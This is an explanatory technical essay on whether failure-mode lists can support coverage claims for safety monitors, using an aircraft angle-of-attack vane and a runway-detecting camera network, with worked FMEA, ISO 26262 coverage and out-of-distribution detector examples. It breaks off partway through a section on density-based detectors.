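# Failure-mode lists as evidence of coverage for sensor monitors and learned perception detectors

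## Sensor monitors, learned perception and the question of coverage

A sensor monitor is a device or program that checks a sensor's output during operation and flags or rejects it when it looks wrong. Aircraft, cars and factories need monitors because a broken sensor often keeps sending plausible numbers. Engineers usually justify a monitor by going through a written list of failure modes and showing which check would catch each one. A failure mode is a way a component's output goes wrong, whatever the physical cause. For example, a pressure gauge with a frozen reading is in the same failure mode whether dirt has jammed the mechanism or the software has hung.

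This argument is hard to apply to machine learning. A neural network that interprets camera images or lidar (laser distance) scans can give a wrong answer when nothing has broken, because the scene differs from its training data. Scenes can differ in an open-ended number of ways, and no agreed list of them exists. Developers have built learned detectors to monitor such networks, and engineers and safety researchers disagree about whether anyone can claim complete coverage for these detectors.

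### A vane and a camera

This section uses two aircraft sensors as examples. The first is the angle-of-attack vane, a small fin near the nose of an aircraft that turns with the airflow. It reports a single number, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. *Measuring the Angle of Attack* (Raab and Fezans, 2024) defines the angle as α = atan2(w, u), where u is the airspeed along the aircraft's long axis and w is the airspeed along its vertical axis. If u is 100 metres per second and w is 5, the angle is just under 3 degrees. Flight computers use the angle to keep an airliner from flying too slowly.

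The other example is a camera that locates the runway on approach. A neural network draws a box around the runway in each image, and other software can work out the aircraft's position from where the runway lies in the image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built an experimental version of the network. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They also specified its operating domain, the conditions in which the system should work: a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft within a defined cone of approach positions, clear daylight, and no fog or rain. The network made an error on about 20% of the test images, but a box counted as correct only if it closely overlapped the true one, and some of the test images lay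 outside the operating domain.

### Four ways for a vane to fail

Textbooks describe sensor failures by the shape of the signal over time. Four shapes recur: stuck, drifting, erratic and biased. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, by Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, gives each a short equation in which X is the true value and Y is the reading.

| Failure | Shape of the signal | Equation | Simple check |
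| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuck | A flat line | Y = C + noise, with C constant | Does the reading move when the aircraft pitches up? |
| Drifting | A curve that slowly leaves the true one | Y = X + δ(t) + noise | Does the gap from a value computed from other sensors keep growing? |
| Erratic | A jagged line with far more scatter than usual | Y = noise, in the extreme case | Is the spread of recent readings above a limit? |
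| Biased | The right curve at the wrong height | Y = X + δ + noise, with δ constant | Does the reading disagree with the other vanes? |

Boeing uses a version of the check for a stuck vane in its enhanced angle-of-attack system for the 737 MAX. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*, the software checks whether the vanes respond as the aircraft pitches up during takeoff, and can mark any that do not as faulty.

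Each of these checks misses some failures, including the comparison between vanes. In the arrangement that Raab and Fezans describe, an airliner has three air data systems, and the computers discard whichever one differs from the other two. But the true angle barely changes in steady cruise, so the reading from a vane that freezes there stays close to the others for a long time. And if ice stops two vanes at the same time, the computers can discard the one that still works.

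A computed angle of attack avoids the problem of shared ice. The aircraft's inertial system, which senses acceleration and rotation, can supply one without touching the outside air, but it does not measure wind. An updraught of 5 metres per second, met at 100 metres per second, puts a healthy vane almost 3 degrees away from the inertial value. To avoid false alarms in such gusts, a monitor has to tolerate a gap of that size, so it would miss a bias of 2 degrees. Researchers often test on larger errors. For example, *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), which presents a neural-network fault detector for air data sensors, uses injected vane offsets of 5 to 10 degrees.

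The list of four is partly a convention. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, name nine kinds of fault, including spikes and saturation (a sensor pinned at the end of its range). Balaban and colleagues use five basic categories, plus intermittent versions of them, and note that the field has no agreed way to classify or name sensor faults. *Augmented Imagefication*, for instance, uses "drift" to mean a constant offset, which most other authors would call a bias. Balaban and colleagues simulated their faults because, they note, few real ones have been recorded.

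### How engineers write the list down

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a bottom-up table. The analyst takes each component in turn, asks how its output could go wrong, and records the effect and the means of detection. A row for the vane, based on the icing case in Raab and Fezans, might read:

| Component | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
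| Angle-of-attack vane | Stuck at its last value | Ice, with the vane heating off | Low-speed protection works from an old angle | Vote against the other two vanes; late if the vane sticks in steady cruise |

Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst picks one dangerous event and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An OR gate means that any one of the branches below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. Here is a small tree for the vane:

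```
The flight computers use a wrong angle of attack
└─ OR
   ├─ Ice freezes two vanes at the same angle
   └─ AND
      ├─ One vane gives a wrong reading
      └─ The voting software fails to reject it
```

Two minimal combinations lead to the top event here: the pair of events under the AND gate, and a single event, icing that disables two vanes at once. A designer would want to deal with the icing first. Analysts can also assign a probability to each bottom event and calculate the probability of the top event. *Safety Analysis of a Certifiable Air Data System Based on Synthetic Sensors* (2021) uses both FMEA and fault trees to analyze a system for small aircraft. FMEA supplies failure rates for individual parts, and the fault trees combine them into failure rates for functions such as the airspeed calculation.

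Neither method includes a way to check whether the analysis is complete. If an analyst overlooks a failure mode, nothing in the finished analysis shows that it is missing. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst judges realistic.

### A working camera and an unfamiliar scene

The camera introduces distribution shift, a problem these tables were not made for. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose every training image shows a dry runway at midday. In use, a low sun may add glare and long shadows, a runway still wet after rain may reflect the sky and make the paint hard to see, and a dirty lens may smear part of the picture. These change how the image looks while the runway stays the same, and Dario and colleagues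 class such changes as covariate shifts, or shifts in appearance. If an airport paints markings in a style that none of the training runways had, the content of the scene has changed, which they call a semantic shift.

Some of these cases fall inside the operating domain. A low sun on a clear day and a runway still wet from an earlier shower violate none of the conditions that Dario and colleagues wrote down, so a monitor that only enforces the operating domain would not flag either.

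An out-of-distribution detector is a program that flags inputs unlike a model's training data. Dario and colleagues built a deliberately simple one that measures four properties of each image, including brightness, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training set. Such a detector has a fair chance of flagging strong glare, but it would probably miss new markings because they hardly change the image's overall brightness.

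Detecting unfamiliar images is also different from detecting wrong answers. This detector rejected about 19% of the ordinary test images. The network had misclassified roughly a fifth of those, which is close to its error rate on all the images, so a rejection gave almost no information about whether the network was wrong. When the team added a medium level of random noise, the detector rejected every image, including the 40% that the network still classified correctly. The detector worked as designed in both cases, because it is meant to spot unusual inputs, but a safety engineer cares about the network's errors.

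A broken camera is a different problem from a working camera that shows the network something unfamiliar. Two standards for road vehicles make roughly this distinction, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify sensor problems. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, which includes hardware, calibration and software faults such as dead pixels or a misaligned camera. ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously because of performance limits, and interference from the surroundings falls under it. The conditions that set off such behaviour, such as glare, are called triggering conditions.

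The dirty lens is hard to classify under this distinction. The dirt comes from outside, so it would count as environmental in the scheme of Possenti and colleagues, while a scratch on the same lens would be a hardware fault. Yet the network may receive much the same blurred image from either. A low sun is a clearer case because no component has failed. An FMEA lists how each component can fail, so its table has no natural row for a low sun.

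Ice on a vane also comes from the surroundings, but the vane outputs a single number, and the effects of weather on it tend to appear as one of a few familiar patterns. An image consists of many numbers, and no one has reduced the ways it can mislead a network to a similarly short list.

### Three meanings of complete coverage

People who say that a monitor's coverage is complete may be making any of three different claims.

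Whether a list includes every failure mode is a question of assumption coverage, the probability that a failure which occurs is of a kind the designers assumed. The term comes from the literature on fault-tolerant computing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis et al. distinguish it from how well the fault-handling mechanism works. They doubt that anyone can check assumption coverage precisely, because that would take knowledge of the technology and its use that "exceeds by far what is generally achievable". They give this as one reason why aerospace specifications state the types and numbers of faults that a system must tolerate.

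Engineers can test the claim that a monitor catches every listed mode by injecting each listed fault and counting how many the monitor detects. The claim can be true even when the list is short. Balaban and colleagues include a fault called scaling, in which the sensor multiplies the true value by some factor, but the list of four above omits it. A vane that reads 20% low is off by 0.6 degrees when the true angle is 3 degrees, and by 3 degrees when the true angle is 15. A monitor could pass every test for stuck, drifting, erratic and biased signals and still miss this fault in cruise, and the error would grow as the aircraft neared a stall.

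**The rate of missed failures is below a stated figure.** Sun and Gebre-Egziabher (2021), in *Air data fault detection and isolation for small UAS*, use a claim of this form for small drones. They define integrity risk as the probability that a hazardous fault goes undetected, and pair it with continuity risk, the probability of an alarm when there is no fault. Both are needed because a monitor that rejected everything would never miss a fault. Targets can be strict. For large airliners, the probability of a catastrophic failure condition must be below one in a billion per flight hour. A claim about rates can hold even if the list of failure modes is incomplete, provided that the missing modes are rare enough, but showing this requires an estimate of how often failures that nobody has thought of will occur.

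A monitor's detection coverage is the share of failures it detects, weighted by how often each occurs. It depends on both the list and the checks. For the vane, engineers have at least a conventional list to start from. It is unclear which of the three claims, if any, they can make for a learned detector that watches a camera. Five competing views differ largely on two factual questions: how complete the conventional lists have been, and how well perception monitors perform under conditions that no one listed.

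- A coverage claim needs a closed list of failure modes, so a detector without such a list cannot support one.
- A detector trained on normal data needs no list, because it can flag any departure from normal, including departures that no one foresaw.
- Engineers can list the hazards to cameras and lidar after all, as Possenti and colleagues try to do with five categories of fault and 94 routines for injecting them into camera, lidar and radar data.
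- Engineers can list the wrong outputs even if they cannot list the causes, and a monitor can then check the outputs, as in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), where a runtime check rejects faulty outputs from a network that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from runway images.
- No list will ever be complete, but statistics or tests can put an upper limit on how much the omissions matter.

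## The view that a coverage claim needs a closed list of failure modes

On this view, a coverage figure such as 94% has to be a fraction of all the failures the sensor will have in service, and engineers can only estimate that total by listing every failure mode and how often each occurs. A detector that monitors a camera has no such list. Its developers can report how many test images it handled correctly, but on this view that result doesn't support any claim about failures in service.

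### Calculating the figure

The safety engineer lists the failure modes, gives each a share of the sensor's failure rate, and matches each to a check. The engineer then injects each fault in tests to see how often the check catches it, and adds up the failures that the checks miss. The table shows these steps for an invented example, a vane that fails once per 100,000 hours on average.

| Mode | Share of failures | Failures per hour | Detected | Undetected failures per hour |
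| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuck | 40% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 0.40 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Drifting | 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 2.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Biased | 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 2.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Erratic | 15% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 95% | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.35% | 5.65 × 10⁻⁷ |

The monitor misses about one failure every 1.8 million hours. Drift accounts for nearly half of the misses, even though sensors stick more often than they drift, so the engineer would probably work on the drift check next.

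The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses the same sum. In part 5, on hardware, ISO (2018) gives the diagnostic coverage of a component with failure modes x, y and z as

K = X·Kx + Y·Ky + Z·Kz, with X + Y + Z = 100%

where X is the share of failures in mode x, and Kx is the share of those that the monitor detects. The closed list enters through the condition that the shares add up to 100%. A mode that is on the list but has no check causes no trouble, because it goes into the sum with a detection rate of zero. A mode that is missing from the list has no share at all, and the listed modes then have shares that are too large.

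Even for listed modes, the share of failures assigned to each can be rough. *Quantification of Plausibility Cross-checks in Safety Related Control System Architecture Design* (Williams, 2019) lists suppliers, handbooks and examinations of returned parts as the sources engineers use for these shares. For a new design, Williams starts from estimates, such as 30% of a transducer's failures leaving it stuck and 10% giving it an offset. Errors in the shares have a moderate effect on coverage. If the invented vane drifted in 40% of failures and stuck in 25%, its coverage would fall from 94.35% to 93%, and the monitor would miss about a quarter more failures.

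The detection rates also depend on choices. A comparison between two sensors catches only differences above a chosen threshold, so its detection rate depends on that threshold and on how large the errors tend to be. Granig, Hammerschmidt and Zangl (2017), in *Calculation of Failure Detection Probability on Safety Mechanisms of Correlated Sensor Signals*, derive coverage figures for this kind of check from typical failure-probability distributions of the sensors' parts, and consider drift with temperature and age. If a vane's offsets are spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees, an alarm threshold of 1 degree catches 90% of them, while a threshold of 2 degrees, which an engineer might choose to avoid false alarms, catches 80%.

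ISO warns that even a check with high typical coverage achieves much less if it runs too rarely to catch a fault before it causes harm. For example, Boeing's check during takeoff that the vanes respond cannot catch a vane that freezes later in the flight.

### Fault injection as evidence

Engineers support the detection rates by causing faults on purpose. The blog post *fail safe mechanisms must be tested* (2014) explains that a safety case assumes each protection works, so someone has to inject the corresponding failure to check that it does.

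Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, turned this into a way to measure coverage. Each experiment combines a fault with a task for the system to run, and records whether and when the system detects any resulting error. The estimate of coverage at time t is the fraction of experiments with a detection by then. Some faults never produce an error, for instance when the system never uses the damaged part, and the team leaves these out when measuring how well the system handles errors. The result is a conditional probability, which the engineer still has to combine with the rate at which faults occur.

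Arlat and colleagues recommend keeping bias low by sampling both the faults and the activities from those expected in operation. If a test engineer freezes the vane's signal only during climbs, when the true angle keeps changing, the vote between vanes will work very well. Freezing it at random moments of real flights will include a lot of steady cruise, where the same vote can take a long time to detect the fault. Both methods give a detection rate for "stuck", but only the rate from random moments belongs in the table. Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*, develop estimates for experiments that divide the faults and activities into classes and sample each class separately.

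### The lists in the standards

Annex D of ISO 26262-5 is the closest thing the car industry has to an official list of failure modes. For sensors, it lists four "typical failure modes to be covered": out-of-range readings, offsets, readings stuck in range, and oscillations. Drift is not listed, so an engineer has to add it or treat it as a growing offset. The same entry calls for detailed analysis, and the table's introduction states that the listing "does not claim exhaustiveness". The annex is also classed as informative, which in a standard means that it provides guidance rather than requirements.

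ISO grades the checks as low, medium or high, and describes these grades as corresponding to "typical coverage levels" of 60%, 90% and 99%. Here are the grades for sensors, with examples of what each check might be on a vane:

| Check | Grade | Possible check on a vane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid range | Low | Is the reading within the vane's physical travel? |
| On-line monitoring | Low | Does the reading change when the aircraft pitches up? |
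| Rationality check | Medium | Does the reading fit the airspeed and the inertial data? |
| Correlation with another sensor | High | Does a second vane agree? |
| Comparison or voting | High | Do two of the three vanes outvote the other one? |
| Test pattern | High | Does the electronics give the right output for a known test signal? |

The grade for voting applies only if the data change within the test interval, so the vote is weak in steady cruise, when they may not. An engineer also cannot copy 99% from the table without a rationale, because ISO expects the claimed figure to be supported by something like fault injection or an analytical argument. A good enough justification can support a claim of up to 100%.

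The 2011 edition, which Williams follows, tied the grades more directly to the list. A monitor for the sensor itself had to cover out-of-range and stuck readings to claim 60% coverage. It also had to cover offsets to claim 90%, and both offsets and oscillation to claim 99%. The 2018 edition uses the same list for all three grades.

Aircraft engineers work from a general process instead of a standard list of sensor modes. The current guidelines, SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) and its European equivalent, ED-135, include both fault trees and FMEA. Engineers compare the fault tree's top-event probability with a limit, which usually comes from the hazard assessment, according to the news site Nordot. The 2023 revision added methods such as cascading effects analysis, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety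 Assessment Structure*. That analysis follows a failure's effects through the aircraft, so the analyst still has to think of the failure first.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, allows other methods. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes acceptable means of compliance but "not the only means", and presents them as a supplement to engineering judgment. Its older guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, also allowed for gaps in the analysis by including safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions" among its design principles.

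So neither industry's guidance supports the strict form of this view, that the list must be provably complete. Engineers make coverage claims with lists they know could have gaps, and the important question is then how large the gaps are.

### Assumption coverage as a ceiling

David Powell, a researcher in fault-tolerant computing, published a formula for the effect of such gaps in 1992. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restated it, in essence, as

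Pr(system works) = Pr(system works, given X) × Pr(X) + ε

where X is the set of assumptions behind the design, such as "every failure is one of these four kinds". Pr(X) is the assumption coverage, and ε is the chance that X is false and the system works anyway. Freiling and Armknecht point out that Powell's definition is conditional on the component having failed, so making the component fail less often does not in itself improve its assumption coverage. If ε is small enough to ignore, the system can be no more dependable than Pr(X), however good the rest of the design is.

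The same reasoning applies to a monitor. Let p be the assumption coverage, c the share of listed failures that the monitor detects, and u the share of unlisted failures that it detects. Then

share of failures missed = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − u)

A gap in the list of failure modes weakens a coverage claim most when the claimed coverage is high. If the list is complete, a monitor that catches 99.9% of listed failures misses 0.1% of all failures. If 1% of failures are unlisted and it detects none of those, it misses 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or 1.099%, which is about eleven times as many. The same gap would raise the invented vane's misses from 5.65% to about 6.6%, a much smaller proportional increase, because its checks already miss many of the listed failures.

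The ceiling is higher if the monitor has general checks that can catch unlisted failures. With u at 90%, the misses in the 99.9% example would only double. A vote among three vanes might reach 90%, since it rejects an outlier whatever the shape of its signal. But the engineer would need evidence for that figure, which is hard to get for failures that nobody has described.

Powell's example is a set of computers that back each other up. If designers assume that a broken computer simply stops, they need k + 1 computers to survive k failures. If a broken computer might do anything, including sending different wrong answers to different neighbours, they need 3k + 1. Powell considers a ten-hour mission and computers that fail once in five years on average. If the assumption that they simply stop is right for 99% of failures, the model gives about 4.6 failed missions per million for a pair of computers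 and about 6.8 for a set of three. The third computer makes things worse because it is one more machine that could fail in a way the design does not handle. If the designers instead assume nothing about how one computer will fail and use four, the rate falls to about 0.3 per million.

I think the claim that coverage always needs a closed list of failure modes has a problem, because designers can sometimes add hardware instead.

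Using spare computers and spare vanes requires a different assumption, because they only help if they fail independently. Ice that freezes two vanes at once breaks that assumption.

*The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) calls the written statement of assumed faults the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. The architecture is a network of computers for uses such as steering and braking by wire. Several laboratories ran millions of fault injections over more than ten years to learn which assumptions were realistic. Without an error detector, roughly 50 computers went silent for every one that kept sending when it should not have, so the assumption that a broken computer goes silent had an assumption coverage of about 98%. A guardian circuit at each computer raised the ratio to about 1,000 to 1, or 99.9%. With an independent central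 guardian, the experimenters had seen no exceptions.

These experiments tested the list of failure modes as well as the monitor. An engineer who freezes a vane's signal in software has already chosen the failure mode and can only learn whether the monitor detects it. Some of the laboratories in Kopetz's account exposed chips to alpha particles or injected faults at their pins, and then observed how the output went wrong. One result was a signal at the edge of its specification, which some receivers accept and others reject. Kopetz notes that in a car with electronic brakes, this could cause the two left wheels to brake but not the right ones, and the car would turn.

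Kopetz also wants a never-give-up strategy, which is a plan for faults outside the assumptions. This suggests that he does not expect the list to be complete.

### Why the vane's list looks closed

Engineers have four main reasons to trust a short list for a sensor like the vane.

Because a sensor's output is one number, an erroneous reading at any moment must be missing, out of range, or in range but wrong by some amount. That list is closed, but it is too coarse to design checks from. The usual list of four failure modes describes patterns of error over time, and a list of that kind can have gaps. It omits scaling errors, for example, and brief spikes like those in the angle-of-attack data that made Qantas flight 72 pitch down in 2008.

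**Engineers know the physics of the parts.** A vane has a fin, a bearing, a heater, an angle sensor and some wiring, and an analyst can go through them one at a time. This works best for the simplest parts. For wiring, ISO lists open circuits, added resistance at contacts, three kinds of short circuit and resistive drift between pins, and it is hard to think of much else. The method is least effective for computers, which modern air data systems contain. ISO's entry for a processing unit is "incorrect output", which covers everything only because it is so vague. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, counts unknown failure modes among the unresolved issues with digital control systems. Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer, adds in the talk *Murphy Was an Optimist* that designers dismiss failure modes as "not credible" when they can happen far more often than the requirements allow.

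**Sensors have long service records.** These records are probably the best evidence, because service includes causes that no analyst thought of. SAE International accepts experience from a similar application as a complementary means of assessment when an existing design goes into a derivative aircraft. The strength of this evidence depends on how many failures someone has examined. If engineers examine 300 independent failures and find only listed modes, they can be 95% confident that unlisted modes make up no more than about 1% of failures. At the invented vane's failure rate, 300 failures take 30 million hours of operation. Large fleets can accumulate that many hours, but someone also has to record the failures. *FAIR Sensor Health Monitoring of Flight Test Data* (Klein, 2023) describes a German research aircraft that displays sensor errors to its pilots but cannot record the messages.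 Staff may discover a sensor failure weeks after the flight.

**Engineers can inject every fault on the list.** For example, they can add an offset to a recorded signal with one line of code. Such tests help estimate detection rates, but they provide no evidence that the list is complete unless the injected faults are physical ones like those in Kopetz's account.

Together these reasons make it plausible, but do not prove, that a simple vane's list has high assumption coverage. The view is therefore stronger as the comparative claim that engineers have some grounds for estimating the assumption coverage of a vane's list but none for a camera's.

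### Applying the method to a camera

Supporters of this view give five reasons, some much stronger than others, why the method does not carry over to camera or lidar perception.

Engineers sort vane readings into a few signal shapes because they understand which differences matter. They lack that understanding for images. The most familiar explanation for why image failures can't be listed is that images have too many dimensions, but vane readings have many too. A minute of them at ten per second is 600 numbers, and nobody lists all the ways in which those can be unusual. A one-megapixel colour image has three million numbers, which makes it harder to learn which differences matter, but this is a difference of degree.

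Another argument is that the causes lie outside the device, and the standards do treat such causes separately. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives that standard's definition of a malfunction as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to the design intent", and a camera that accurately shows a low sun is working as intended. The guide from the German car industry association, VDA (2025), accordingly has separate entries for failure mode and diagnostic analysis, the kind of table used above, and for hazards that arise without a malfunction. But this separation is a way of dividing work between standards, and engineers have no difficulty including ice, an external cause, in the analysis of a vane. ISO (2019) likewise asks engineers to analyse the events that trigger hazards in sensors and algorithms, and the view that hazards to cameras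 can be listed builds on that kind of work.

The argument from the trained network is stronger. An engineer can work out what a vane offset of 2 degrees does to the flight computer, because the computer follows written rules, but nobody can work out from a neural network's design what glare will do to it. The "effect" column of the FMEA therefore has to come from tests, and retraining the network can change every entry. Developers can pay to rerun the tests for each condition on their list, but the greater loss is that earlier service experience may no longer apply. Ten million hours with one version of a vane are good evidence about the next ten million, whereas the same hours with one version of a network may be weak evidence about its successor.

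Engineers can work around the lack of failure-rate data, at least for conditions that someone has named. They can use astronomy and flight schedules to work out how often the sun is low and straight ahead on approach, and run tests to measure how often the network then fails. If, hypothetically, the sun is in that position on 2% of approaches and the network fails on 5% of those, glare causes an error on one approach in a thousand. Engineers cannot make this estimate for unnamed conditions, but the same is true of a vane's unnamed failure modes.

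The failure rates are a bigger problem. The vane's monitor misses 5.65% of failures, which is tolerable only because the vane fails once in 100,000 hours. The runway network built by Dario and colleagues made an error on about 20% of test images, so a monitor that missed 5.65% of those errors would miss one on about every 90 images. The comparison is harsh, since the test was strict and errors per image are not the same as failures per hour. Still, most of the safety in the vane's calculation comes from the vane's own reliability, and a monitor for the network would have to catch a larger share of errors to compensate for the network's lower reliability.

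Finally, no one can deliberately inject a distribution shift or a vane failure that no one has imagined. But in experiments like those Kopetz describes, the experimenters supplied a physical disturbance and the hardware produced failure modes they had not chosen. Perception engineers lack a good counterpart to these experiments. A simulator can combine glare, rain and worn paint in ways its programmers never considered, and may well produce surprises, but it cannot produce a condition they left out. Flying real approaches can expose the camera to such conditions, but rare ones will appear only as often as they occur. Engineers also cannot easily meet Arlat and colleagues' condition that test cases be a sample of what the system will meet in operation, because nobody knows the distribution of scenes that a runway camera will see over its working life.

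## The view that a detector trained on normal data needs no list

Supporters of this view would replace the list of ways a scene can mislead the runway network with a model fitted to images from ordinary approaches. The detector would reject any new image that doesn't fit the model. Nobody would have to foresee glare, a dirty lens or a new style of runway marking, because each departs from normal. The detector would therefore cover conditions that a list leaves out.

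Conventional monitors already include checks of this kind. The vote among three vanes rejects an outlier whatever the shape of its signal, so it can catch failures that nobody listed. Normal data are also easy to get, because ordinary flights produce normal images in bulk, while recorded faults are so rare that Balaban and colleagues simulated theirs. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, call the alternative of defining anomalies by hand laborious if not impossible, although they also criticise a popular way of automating it.

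The argument holds only if the model of normal images is accurate and every harmful image falls outside it. The second condition can fail when a camera freezes and keeps sending its last good frame. Every frame is then a normal image, and a detector that examines one image at a time will accept them all. It would miss "stuck", the first failure mode on the vane's list. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a detector that would probably do better, because it summarises a window of recent observations, including the differences between successive ones, which drop to zero in a frozen feed. But a developer has to think of giving the detector several frames, and the obvious reason to do so is that cameras can freeze.

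### How a detector scores an image

Detectors differ mainly in the number they compute from each image. The simplest ones use the confidence of the network they are monitoring. A classifier's last layer outputs one number f for each class, and the softmax function turns these into shares that add up to 1:

share of class k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c)

The detector takes the largest share as its confidence score and rejects the image if that share is low. Outputs of 5, 1 and 0 for "runway", "taxiway" and "road" give a confidence of 98%, while outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also describes an energy score, which in its simplest form is log Σ exp(f_c). This score reflects the overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards. Outputs of 1, −3 and −4 also give a confidence of 98%, but the evidence for every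 class is weaker than with outputs of 5, 1 and 0, so the energy score is 1.0 instead of 5.0.

Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the last. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write in essence as

squared distance = min over classes c of (e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ

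where e is the new image's features, μ_c is the average for class c in training, and Σ describes how the features vary together. The formula measures distance in units of the usual spread. If one feature normally varies by 1 and an unrelated one by 10, a departure of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first case and only 0.25 in the second.

A density detector doesn't need the runway network. Its developers train a generative model on the images to estimate a probability density p(x), and the detector rejects images with low p(x). A reconstruction detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector uses the size of the error as its score. But *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* notes that highly expressive autoencoders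 may rebuild some abnormal inputs just as well as normal ones, so the detector can miss them.

### Setting a threshold from normal data

Developers can set the threshold for any of these scores without a single abnormal image. Suppose they hold back 999 normal images from training, compute an abnormality score for each, and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new normal image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) presents a detector built from statistical tests and includes a proof of this kind of control over false alarms. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly fitted, but the detector should then miss more abnormal images.

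Normal images do not determine a detector's miss rate. A program that ignores the image and rejects 1% of frames at random has the same false alarm rate as a detector set to reject 1% of normal images, yet it misses 99% of abnormal ones. In the terms Sun and Gebre-Egziabher use for drones, normal data determine the continuity risk but not the integrity risk. Developers can estimate the miss rate by testing the detector on fog, glare and dirt, but the estimate then applies to the list of conditions they chose.

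Even the false alarm rate holds only while normal images stay the same. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on the training data to give 10% false alarms gave 19.4% on new normal data. Thresholds set on held-out data from the new distribution gave 10.0%. Dario and colleagues' runway network was trained on synthetic images, so a detector calibrated on those images could easily raise more alarms than planned on real approaches in good weather.

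### Why the average frame gets the best density score

In high dimensions, an abnormal image is not necessarily improbable, although expecting it to be makes density seem the most natural of the four scores.

In a toy example, a camera has 1,000 pixels whose brightnesses vary independently, each following a bell curve around its own average. If each pixel's deviation from its average is measured in standard deviations, the images follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, centred on the frame in which every pixel is at its average. An image's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared deviations that average 1 each, so a typical image lies about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre. About 95% of images lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from it.

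The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is about 10²¹⁷ times as high at the centre as at a typical image. Yet fewer than one image in a million falls within 28 of the centre, because there is so little volume there. The volume at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 31.6.

A threshold that rejects the 5% of normal images with the lowest density rejects every image at a distance of more than 32.8 from the average frame and accepts the rest. The average frame is at distance zero, so it gets the best possible score, although a working camera would practically never produce it. A camera that sends this frame continuously is much like a vane stuck in the middle of its range.

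Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use a similar example, with a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image. They propose rejecting images whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Their typicality test accepts a single image if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images, and ε comes from resampling held-out normal images. The table applies both rules to the toy camera, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

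| Image | Distance from centre | Density threshold | Typicality test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary frame | 31.6 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ordinary frame with heavy random noise | 44.7 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Average frame | 0 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Ordinary frame with half the contrast, as in fog | 15.8 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Average frame with every pixel one standard deviation brighter | 31.6 | Accepts | Accepts |
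| Ordinary frame with glare that sets 5 pixels to +3 | 32.2 | Accepts | Accepts |

The fog row is the most worrying for a density threshold. Losing contrast moves the image towards the centre of the distribution, so the detector rates a foggy frame as more normal than a clear one. The typicality test rejects the foggy frame but still accepts the last two frames.

Density models trained on real images, which are not Gaussian, show a similar pattern. Nalisnick and colleagues report that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested.

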